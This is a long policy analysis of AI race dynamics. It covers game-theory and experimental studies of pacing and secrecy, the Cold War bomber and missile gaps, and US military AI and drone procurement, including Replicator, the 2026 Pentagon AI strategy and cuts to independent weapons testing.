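Companies usually show their rivals only the models they have released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what happens when companies keep more advanced models hidden for a time. In the paper's setup, firms can change speed at any time, and disaster is possible only when the most advanced technology exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Firms are "pacing" when they advance together at that rate.

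If the danger is low enough, pacing fails even without secrecy, because each firm does better by racing. Pacing can survive any delay in detecting cheating if the danger is high enough. In between, each firm paces because it expects its rival to respond to cheating by racing. Secrecy weakens this threat. Suppose safety advances at half of a firm's top speed and internal progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that cheats will be three months of full-speed work ahead when its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead if both then race. Beyond a certain delay, each firm does better by cheating, so pacing fails.

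Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release. This matters for the proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow frontier development, because firms that saw only each other's released models would learn of cheating late. Revealing progress makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because in this model both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay.

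#### Sharing the research itself

Showing a rival how capable a model is differs from showing it how to build one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered three companies that would publish all their capability findings at once. None could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added, because its findings would also advance its rivals' models. In Gan's calibration, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Full and immediate sharing would lengthen this to 69 months, the time the companies would choose together.

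Safety audits alone don't slow the race in this model, because each company still has as much to gain from speed. These results rest on assumed inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed in the main case, so the exact number of months means little. Real companies also publish late and keep much of their research private, and Gan notes that published findings would reach foreign rivals. A government that fears a foreign rival is unlikely to want this kind of openness, even if it would welcome better evidence of what the rival can do.

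### How people behave in a race

The models assume rational players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race online in pairs, each acting as a company. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and the choices earned these points:

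| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the prize if they tied. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

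The payoffs gave players a good reason to watch each other. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Always choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival would earn about 109 on average in the 10% group, but only 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group. In the two riskier groups, then, a player with a Safe rival would earn more by also staying Safe. But against a rival who always chose Unsafe, staying Safe would earn only about 5 points, while always choosing Unsafe would earn 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

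Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players in the 90% group did not choose Safe significantly more often than those in the 60% group, and players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

In a further exploratory analysis, the clearest predictor of unsafe choices was the rival's last move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Given the payoffs, this could be sensible self-defence as much as fear. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

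The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice in one full analysis (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out the player's first move, the association was slightly smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point weakly in the opposite direction. All of these analyses were chosen after the main predictions had failed, and each player's moves depended on earlier play, so the findings show associations rather than causes. A new experiment with these analyses registered in advance would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

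#### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that shares both authors, seven language models played the same game. In the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The best predictor of choices was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

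Even a single model responded to its position in opposite ways, depending on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt gave its company's executive a strong taste for risk, the figures rose to 63% when leading and 50% when last.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could reconstruct the state of the race only 37% of the time. A model that loses track of who is ahead can't be reacting meaningfully to its position. The study is therefore poor evidence about how governments or companies would behave, and it doesn't confirm that falling behind causes recklessness.

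#### True positions and false beliefs

Players in the human experiment always saw their rival's true progress. The experiment can't show whether seeing a rival's capability calms a race, because no group played without seeing it. It can show how people react to being behind, but not how they react when they falsely believe they are behind.

To test this directly, researchers would hide the rival's position from some players, show it to others and give a third group a report that was sometimes wrong. They could then offer players a way to check the rival's position and record how many waited for the result. They should also change who suffers from an accident, because in this experiment the setback hit only the player who took the risk, whereas in the formal models a disaster hits everyone.

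### Buying weapons and restricting technology

The lesson that carries over best is that the effect of information depends on what it reveals. Whether a government is developing a technology, buying weapons or considering an export control, it has less reason to hurry if it learns its rival is far behind, and may hurry more if it learns its rival is close. The danger of hidden progress also applies to agreements about buying or restricting, because a side that expects to discover the other's cheating late has less reason to keep its own promise.

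The result that disclosure can raise the risk of disaster is harder to apply to procurement, because it depends on a trade-off between speed and safety. A government that buys more of a proven weapon mostly wastes its own money if the rival was weaker than it thought. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in models of races to build up existing kinds of weapons, better information about rivals tends to reduce the danger. The trade-off returns when a military buys AI systems that nobody has fully tested, because it may accept less testing to get them sooner.

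Restrictions fit the models least well, because they are meant to change the rival's capability, which the models treat as fixed. Taken literally, the formula for a highly decisive public race favours restriction, since a larger lead allows the leader to be safer. With a lead of 0.3 and a cost of losing of 0.5, the leader's safety is 60%. Widening the lead to 0.4 would raise safety to 80%. But if the restriction also made the two sides more hostile and raised the cost of losing to 0.9, safety would fall to 44%, despite the larger lead. The rival may also respond by hiding more of its progress, which would make any later agreement to slow down harder to keep.

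## What did the bomber and missile gaps show?

Between 1955 and 1961, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in long-range bombers and then in missiles. Both beliefs were wrong, and overhead photographs helped correct each one. The government has since declassified many of its estimates, so readers can see who forecast what and which decisions came before the photographs. Much of the record comes from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has an interest in how the story is told.

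### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet Union flew a new jet bomber, which Western analysts called the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts allowed for aircraft under repair and concluded that there might be 40, when the Soviet Union had probably built only ten.

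In 1954 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, forecast about 100 Soviet heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 a new estimate forecast 400 Bison jet bombers and 300 propeller-driven Bears. The analysts admitted that they had too little intelligence to be confident about the planned size of the force, so they reasoned from what Soviet factories could build and what they thought Soviet leaders would need. They also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles, which is roughly what happened. By April 1958 the agencies put the number of heavy bombers in service at 100 to 125.

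The Air Force had the most to gain from high figures, since it flew the American bombers. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, compares the 1957 and 1958 forecasts. In 1957 the agencies expected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tanker aircraft by 1960. The Air Force thought this range covered bombers alone, the Army thought it too high, and the Navy preferred its low end. In 1958 the forecast for 1960 was 100 to 200.

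The United States had begun checking well before then. On 4 July 1956 the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, made its first flight over the Soviet Union, partly to count Bison bombers. By 10 July American aircraft had photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* credits these flights with disproving the gap, but the forecast of up to 600 aircraft came out the following year. The photographs showed only that no Bisons were at those bases when the aircraft flew over. In 1958 analysts became confident that there was no gap, when they could also see that production at the one known Bison factory had virtually stopped.

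American spending had already risen. In the summer of 1956 Congress voted the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower wanted, largely for bombers. The photographs later helped him refuse requests for still more. In October 1957 Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, complained that production cuts had delayed its plans to keep more aircraft on alert. The photographs probably saved some money, but the demand for bombers did not depend on the Bison. In January 1948, seven years before the air display, a presidential commission had called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

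### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real. American analysts were right that the Soviets could build an ICBM but wrong about how many they would deploy and how soon.

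By 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun, and in November he said that a single factory had made 250 missiles in a year. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

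Doubts grew that August. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to have carried out 30 to 40 test launches by then, but they had carried out only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and most of the agencies dropped the idea of a crash effort. They still disagreed widely about its size. These were their forecasts of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963, when later analysis found that there were 91:

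| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or majority view | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 350 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 75–125 | about 250 |

The forecasts for mid-1961 were less accurate. The Soviet Union had four missile launchers by then. In August 1960 the Air Force had expected it to have 200, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

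Every agency had assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they kept testing, the SS-6. It was reliable but enormous, and its supercooled fuel could not be stored on board for long. The Soviets built four launchers for it and waited for a better missile.

The services' disagreements matched their interests. The Air Force controlled the American ICBMs and bombers, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, and the Navy was developing its own submarine-launched nuclear missile, Polaris. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate of August 1960 and thought the footnotes furthered the services' short-term interests. The CIA had no missiles to buy, but Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that its work on the two gaps helped it win a larger role in military intelligence.

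Self-interest doesn't explain all of the error in the forecasts. The State Department bought no missiles, yet its forecast in June 1961 was higher than the majority's. The Army and Navy had good reason to want low figures, but their forecasts were also too high.

The agencies also disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers and could not explain why they saw so few signs of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to find the evidence. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

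#### The Gaither report and the 1960 election

The most influential window argument of the period came from the Gaither committee, which was asked to study fallout shelters but also assessed the Soviet missile threat in its report of November 1957. The Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* summarises the committee's warning that the Soviets might be able to attack with 100 ICBMs by late 1959, which would seriously threaten the American bomber force. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, asked whether that force would be critically vulnerable in 1959 and 1960, before the United States had many ICBMs of its own.

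The committee made about 26 recommendations and placed the highest value on protecting the bombers and strengthening the forces that could strike back. Eisenhower spent more on missiles and civil defence but resisted much of the rest. The report was secret, but its conclusions soon leaked.

Senators who wanted more defence spending, including John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, took up the Air Force's case. In January 1960 the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, gave the Senate lower forecasts, and Johnson demanded to know why the basis for them had changed. The defense secretary had explained a week earlier that analysts had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they intended to build. The change was sensible, but in an election year it also looked like a convenient way to make the gap disappear.

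Kennedy won the presidency that November with Johnson as his running mate. The election was close and involved many other issues, so it is hard to say how much the missile gap mattered. But the alleged gap gave Eisenhower's opponents a charge he could not disprove, because the intelligence was secret and still inconclusive.

### What the photographs changed

Eisenhower approved the CIA's satellite programme, Corona, in February 1958. He also worried about provoking the Soviets, and he stopped U-2 flights over their territory for 16 months at the height of the controversy. The flights ended for good on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. That flight's targets included Plesetsk, site of the only operational Soviet ICBM base, so it might have brought back some of the missing evidence.

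In August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, a Corona satellite returned usable film. The film covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had, but it did not immediately settle whether there was a missile gap. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said that Khrushchev was bluffing. That summer clearer photographs showed two ICBM complexes under construction and ruled out many suspected sites.

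The September 1961 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still dissented, with an estimate of about 50. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear strategy, later recalled that the September estimate was exactly four, but that figure came from a later count.

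The photographs also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. Europeans were therefore right to fear Soviet missiles in 1961.

#### Decisions before the check

The United States had made most of its large commitments before satellite photographs showed whether there was a missile gap. According to Bird and Bird, the government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. That was almost three years before the first satellite film and four years before a clear answer.

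These early decisions are fairly easy to defend. The supposed danger was two years away, and nobody could promise a reliable check by then. Keeping bombers on alert would also have been useful against a small Soviet force, and it was easier to reverse than a large order for missiles.

Kennedy's decisions of early 1961 are harder to justify. In February his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark when it became public. In March Kennedy asked Congress to pay for 29 Polaris submarines instead of 19, and to double production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. Satellites were already returning film, and by May the CIA was reviewing its forecasts, but a firm answer on the gap came only six months after Kennedy's request. If the purpose was to close a gap, the request was probably premature. However, Kennedy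 also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and those were useful regardless of what the Soviets had.

#### Why the build-up continued

Missile procurement did not fall after the missile gap was disproved. The United States went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1967, when it also had 41 Polaris submarines. The force grew this much even though some of the new missiles replaced older ones.

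McNamara gave his explanation in a 1967 speech. He said that in 1961 there had been no evidence that the Soviets planned a large missile force, but they had the industry to build one, and the United States had insured itself against that possibility. The photographs had corrected the claim about existing missiles, but the case for buying now rested on fear of what the Soviets might build, which no photograph could disprove.

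Verification may have prevented an even larger build-up. The Air Force wanted many more Minuteman missiles than it got. Bird and Bird write that the new estimate gave the government a basis for reorganising procurement in 1962 and 1963. They also credit it with exposing Khrushchev's bluff as the Berlin crisis neared its peak. We cannot know how many missiles the United States would have bought without the photographs.

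#### Was caution reasonable?

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the forecasts "reasonable, although erroneous", and there is a good case for this view. The Soviets hid their programme and lied about its size, and they had tested an ICBM successfully while American tests were running into trouble. Analysts made a sensible guess when they assumed that the Soviets would deploy a missile that worked.

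The later Soviet build-up also supports caution. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. An intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault put the Soviet force at 1,527 ICBM launchers by October 1972. The huge force that some people had warned of did appear, about ten years later than they had predicted. But if the Soviets were partly trying to match the United States, American purchases may have helped to create the threat they were meant to counter.

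### Is AI another missile gap?

Several writers have compared the missile gap with current fears about China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the argument that China will win the AI race if the United States slows down as a misreading of what Beijing can do. A *Foreign Policy* article, summarised in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, says that in 1957 the Air Force forecast from Soviet factory capacity that the USSR would have 500 ICBMs by 1960. It argues that Washington is now watching the wrong measure, the quality of the best models, while China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy.

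The error of treating capacity as achievement seems to recur. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many fears about Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Better measurement would not answer that question, just as McNamara could not determine how many missiles were enough by counting Soviet launchers.

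Military displays still have an effect. In September 2025 China paraded drones designed to fly autonomously beside fighter jets. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that Pentagon officials then concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed companies to speed up. This closely resembles 1955, but intelligence agencies also watch factories and weapons deals, so officials may have had better evidence than the parade.

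American AI companies are in a similar position to the Air Force. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used the race with China to seek military contracts and lighter regulation, though it accepts that some of them sincerely believe in it. Their claims are harder to judge than the Air Force's were, because the Air Force had to present its forecasts beside those of the Army and Navy, which had seen much of the same secret evidence and wanted lower figures. A company can publish a warning about China without any such comparison.

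The analogy is weakest on verification. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* notes that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons, and cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake. A security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief says China has models it has not released, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. This resembles the Air Force's argument about undiscovered launch sites, but satellites are unlikely to settle it because they can photograph a data centre without showing what the models inside it can do.

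Current fears also have more basis in one respect, because the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, whereas the United States had about ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union in 1961. A modest error in measuring such a small gap could change which country seems to be ahead, but the missile forecasts had to be wrong by a factor of dozens.

Photographs of launch sites also helped analysts predict the size of the future missile force. A site took around two years to build, so analysts who could see the construction in September 1961 could forecast the force for mid-1963. The majority's range of 75 to 125 included the true figure of 91. They also expected to see any larger programme before it was finished. By contrast, a developer can copy a finished AI model almost instantly onto any suitable chips it has, so even an accurate test of a rival's best model today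 would give much less warning of what the rival will have in two years.

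## How has fear of falling behind changed military purchasing?

Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried to buy drones and AI much faster than its normal procedures allow, and its leaders have usually given competition with China as the reason. In public they have mostly cited the size of China's armed forces and the expectation, common in Washington, that China would be ready to invade Taiwan in 2027. They have seldom cited anything a Chinese AI system can do.

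### The 2027 date

In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned that China might move against Taiwan within a few years. People in Washington began to speak of a "Davidson window", according to Fox News. In February 2023 CIA director William Burns said that Chinese leader Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready to invade by 2027.

Burns was describing an order to prepare, but many people took it as an invasion date. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China was more careful, saying that China expected to be strong enough by the end of 2027 to win a war over Taiwan, according to an extract published by Small Wars Journal. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) explains that Xi wanted his forces to be able to do this if he gave the order.

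In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification, according to Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The agencies also thought that Chinese officials saw an invasion as extremely difficult and likely to fail. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that this assessment contradicts the common reading of Burns's statement.

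The two reports are compatible, since a government can prepare for a war it has not decided to fight, but people easily confuse them. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) described the intelligence agencies as appearing to retract a Pentagon projection that Beijing *wanted* to take Taiwan by force as early as 2027. American forecasts of Soviet missiles had raised the same problem in 1960.

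There is a good argument for basing weapons purchases on what a rival could do, because its intentions can change in a week and weapons take years to build. But that argument doesn't make 2027, which is also the centenary of the Chinese army, especially important. If China is ready by then, it will still be ready in 2028, and American weapons that arrive late would still be useful.

The intelligence agencies did not settle the question either. They can count landing ships in satellite images, but they cannot observe a decision that Xi has not made. The Star points out that the public version of their assessment did not explain their reasoning, and that it was published as President Trump was softening his tone towards China. The Washington Times (2026) said they had minimised the threat.

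### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to supply "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones and other uncrewed craft cheap enough for commanders to risk losing. Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD's Replicator Program*, quotes the target as "multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months.

In the launch speech, Hicks said Replicator would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*). She called the Cold War rival "slow and lumbering" compared with today's China (Defence Connect, *US officials detail 'Replicator' plan for attritable autonomous systems*). She also wanted Chinese leaders to decide against aggression every day "between now and 2027, 2035, 2049 and beyond" (Audacy,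 *Department of Defense wants a droid Army to counter China*).

The claim about mass was well supported because outsiders can count ships and missiles, but it was not about Chinese AI. Although Hicks mentioned 2027, she described deterrence as a task that would last for decades.

#### Why drones, and why two years?

The fullest account of the programme is *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), by Hicks and her speechwriter, who have an obvious interest in the programme's reputation. They write that the main motive was the urgency created by China's military progress, but their chronology suggests that reforming the Pentagon was at least as important.

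In June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, proposed that the department's leaders bet heavily on a single type of equipment to force wider changes in purchasing. She and Hicks at first called the idea a "Trojan Horse". Hicks chose drones only after that, partly because she thought the armed services had resisted them for years. She also hoped to revive American drone makers, since the Chinese company DJI had nearly monopolized the commercial market for small drones.

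The two-year deadline came from the budget cycle. Hicks saw the five-year plan beginning with the 2025 budget as the Biden administration's last major chance to move money into autonomous systems, and Congress would want to see progress first. This was also a closing window, but it was in Washington and had an end date Hicks knew.

Before Replicator's launch, a small team checked whether enough suitable systems were nearly ready and estimated the cost at about $500 million a year for two years. Hicks kept the plan from most of the department so that nobody could delay or weaken it, and the Pentagon chose the systems only after she had announced the plan. Two months later, the chairman of a House Armed Services Committee panel was still asking what Replicator was and whether it could work.

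#### Did it work?

The first Replicator systems reached troops in the spring of 2024, about nine months after the announcement. A former official quoted by Hicks and Sherman said the Pentagon had delivered "hundreds" by June 2025 and had thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman do not know whether it delivered thousands by the end of August. That year the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised "enormous strides toward" the target, which suggests the programme had not reached it. The Pentagon then moved Replicator to Special Operations Command, and *The Wall Street Journal* gave delays as one reason.

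Replicator therefore probably missed its target, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm. The Pentagon publicized the goal to deter China and encourage industry, but kept most of the details secret to hide them from China. Congress also passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

The original decision to launch Replicator does not look premature. It cost about $1 billion, a small sum by Pentagon standards. Its premise about Chinese forces was sound, and cheap drones would be useful even if China never attacked Taiwan. The later expansion is harder to judge. In July 2025 Congress passed a spending package that, by Hicks and Sherman's estimate, put $4 billion to $8 billion into the same kinds of equipment. If Congress had waited two months, it could have seen whether Replicator met its first target, but the war in Ukraine had already provided better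 evidence about cheap drones than Replicator could.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth made a broader argument for speed on 9 January 2026, when he signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and asks officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

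Hegseth does not define alignment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, interprets the term as AI researchers do, to mean making sure AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. It considers the urgency appropriate but expects alignment to become more important.

The strategy starts with seven "pace-setting projects":

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Bring elite combat units and technology developers together to test ways of fighting with and against AI |
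| Agent Network | Develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Build faster AI simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models |
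| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for administrative work |

Each project has a single leader, who must report progress every month and have users demonstrate a first version within six months. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and has made this a main criterion for buying models.

Hegseth applies the same judgment about risk to all seven projects, although a mistake would do far more harm in some than in others. An AI agent that drafts a bad contract wastes an official's time, but one that helps to choose targets could get people killed. In the decision model, the loss from acting wrongly (L) is small in the first case and very large in the second, so moving fast may well be right for office software without being right for weapons.

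#### How the Pentagon will measure success

Hegseth calls adoption rates and the speed of each development cycle "decisive variables". Officials will rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on measures of a system's use and its effect on the mission. *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in Inkstick, objects that success will depend on the rate of adoption rather than on reliability or performance.

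That is somewhat unfair, since Hegseth asks for evidence of impact and for constant experiments in the field. But officials can count users and days immediately, while they may not know in peacetime how a system for managing battles would affect a war, so speed is likely to matter more in practice. Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

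#### What is the evidence about rivals?

The memorandum names no rival and contains no evidence about any. Hegseth asserts that the United States already leads its adversaries in bringing AI into its armed forces and says the country must build on this lead. A classified annex covers further projects and might contain intelligence about other countries, but he cites none to support his argument.

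A country that is ahead can still have reason to hurry, as Anthropic argued about the American lead over China, but that depends on how large the lead is and how quickly it is shrinking. Hegseth gives no figure for either. In the race models, a leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful. Hegseth's claim that speed wins also assumes that the race is highly decisive, and he offers no support for that assumption.

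Others doubt the premise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, another think tank, sees the projects mainly as a way to make a sprawling department adopt AI. The institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) calls them a plausible way to "leapfrog China", which fits poorly with an existing American lead. CNAS says that the Chinese military has been looking to use language models in command and intelligence, but this does not show how well the systems work.

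The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy for the Navy and Marine Corps repeats the judgment that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The strategy calls for language models and AI agents on warships.

### Cuts to independent testing

By the time Hegseth signed the strategy, the Pentagon had reduced its ability to find out whether new weapons work. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials and is independent of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

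The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff told the auditors that they had to oversee more programmes, some of them in fields they did not know. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. When work stopped on a support contract, the office also struggled for about two months to get test data.

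The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the fall was routine, because programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The larger gap in oversight is in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

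GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts, and it found that some procedures had become simpler. The office also set up new units for cyber and space. But it closed its unit for emerging technologies and other subjects about seven months before the Pentagon began its rush to adopt AI.

It is hard to say how much fear of China influenced the reorganization of the Pentagon's testing office. According to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, Hegseth said that some of the work was redundant and that the office was slowing the deployment of good weapons. He also expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he explained his wider approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should take more chances in its purchasing so that troops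 face less danger in combat.

That trade makes sense only if the weapons work. Independent testers can tell the Pentagon whether a purchase would help if China were catching up, though not whether it is. Japan's leaders never seriously asked the equivalent question in 1941.

### The cost of being slow

Hegseth is right that the old system has serious drawbacks. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Pentagon now expects a major programme to take more than 12 years to deliver its first usable equipment. Troops rely on older equipment during delays. The Air Force has had to spend heavily to keep 40- or 50-year-old tanker aircraft in service because their replacements were late. The Space Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites, then cancelled it in April 2026.

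Buying quickly can also save lives. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles although no senior official supported him. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops riding in them were about 75% lower than in Humvees. The Pentagon built, tested and delivered the vehicles at the same time, but it used proven technology and didn't have to guess what the enemy might be able to do in four years, because roadside bombs were already killing soldiers.

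AI has a similar advantage in routine work. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that AI can produce contracts in hours rather than weeks, and that treating it as something to research further would delay these gains. Officials can check a draft contract before signing it, so they have little reason to wait for a perfect model.

#### Equipment bought and then stored

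The Army's augmented-reality headsets show that buying quickly is not the same as learning quickly. The Army has produced nearly 10,000 of the first two versions since 2018. They do not meet soldiers' needs, and the Army will put them into storage, except for some it may use for tests. After eight years and three attempts, it still has no headset it can use in combat.

Critics can cite the eight years as evidence of slow purchasing and the 10,000 headsets as evidence of haste. GAO blames a combination of the two, in which the Pentagon commits money before it knows whether a design will work and then takes years to admit that it does not. The Navy likewise ordered six frigates for more than $3.4 billion before it had finished the basic design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

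Successful companies, by contrast, give users a simple version early, reconsider the case for the product at least every six months and save their largest investments for proven designs, according to GAO. An army could probably have learned most of what it learned from 10,000 headsets by giving soldiers a few hundred.

The Pentagon has some experience of this approach. Hicks and Sherman describe a scheme that tested 23 experimental projects in the field and found nine ready for further development and production. Early use was a cheap way to learn this because the Pentagon had not yet ordered the other 14 in bulk. The same reasoning supports buying in stages that depend on test results.

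Early use teaches much less if nobody records what goes wrong. Acting before checking a claim is also easier to justify if officials start a check at once and can reverse the decision. Cutting the test office makes both harder. GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test repeatedly as designs change and keep asking users for feedback. These measures would let the Pentagon move quickly without giving up independent checks.

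### Other reasons to hurry

The war in Ukraine would probably have led the Pentagon to buy far more drones even without a deadline over Taiwan. In a December 2024 speech, reported in Air University's *Hicks discusses future character of warfare in London keynote address*, Hicks linked Replicator to the use of cheap autonomous weapons in the war. When she launched Replicator, Russia, Ukraine and Iran had only begun to expand production, and they have since made tens of thousands of these weapons a month.

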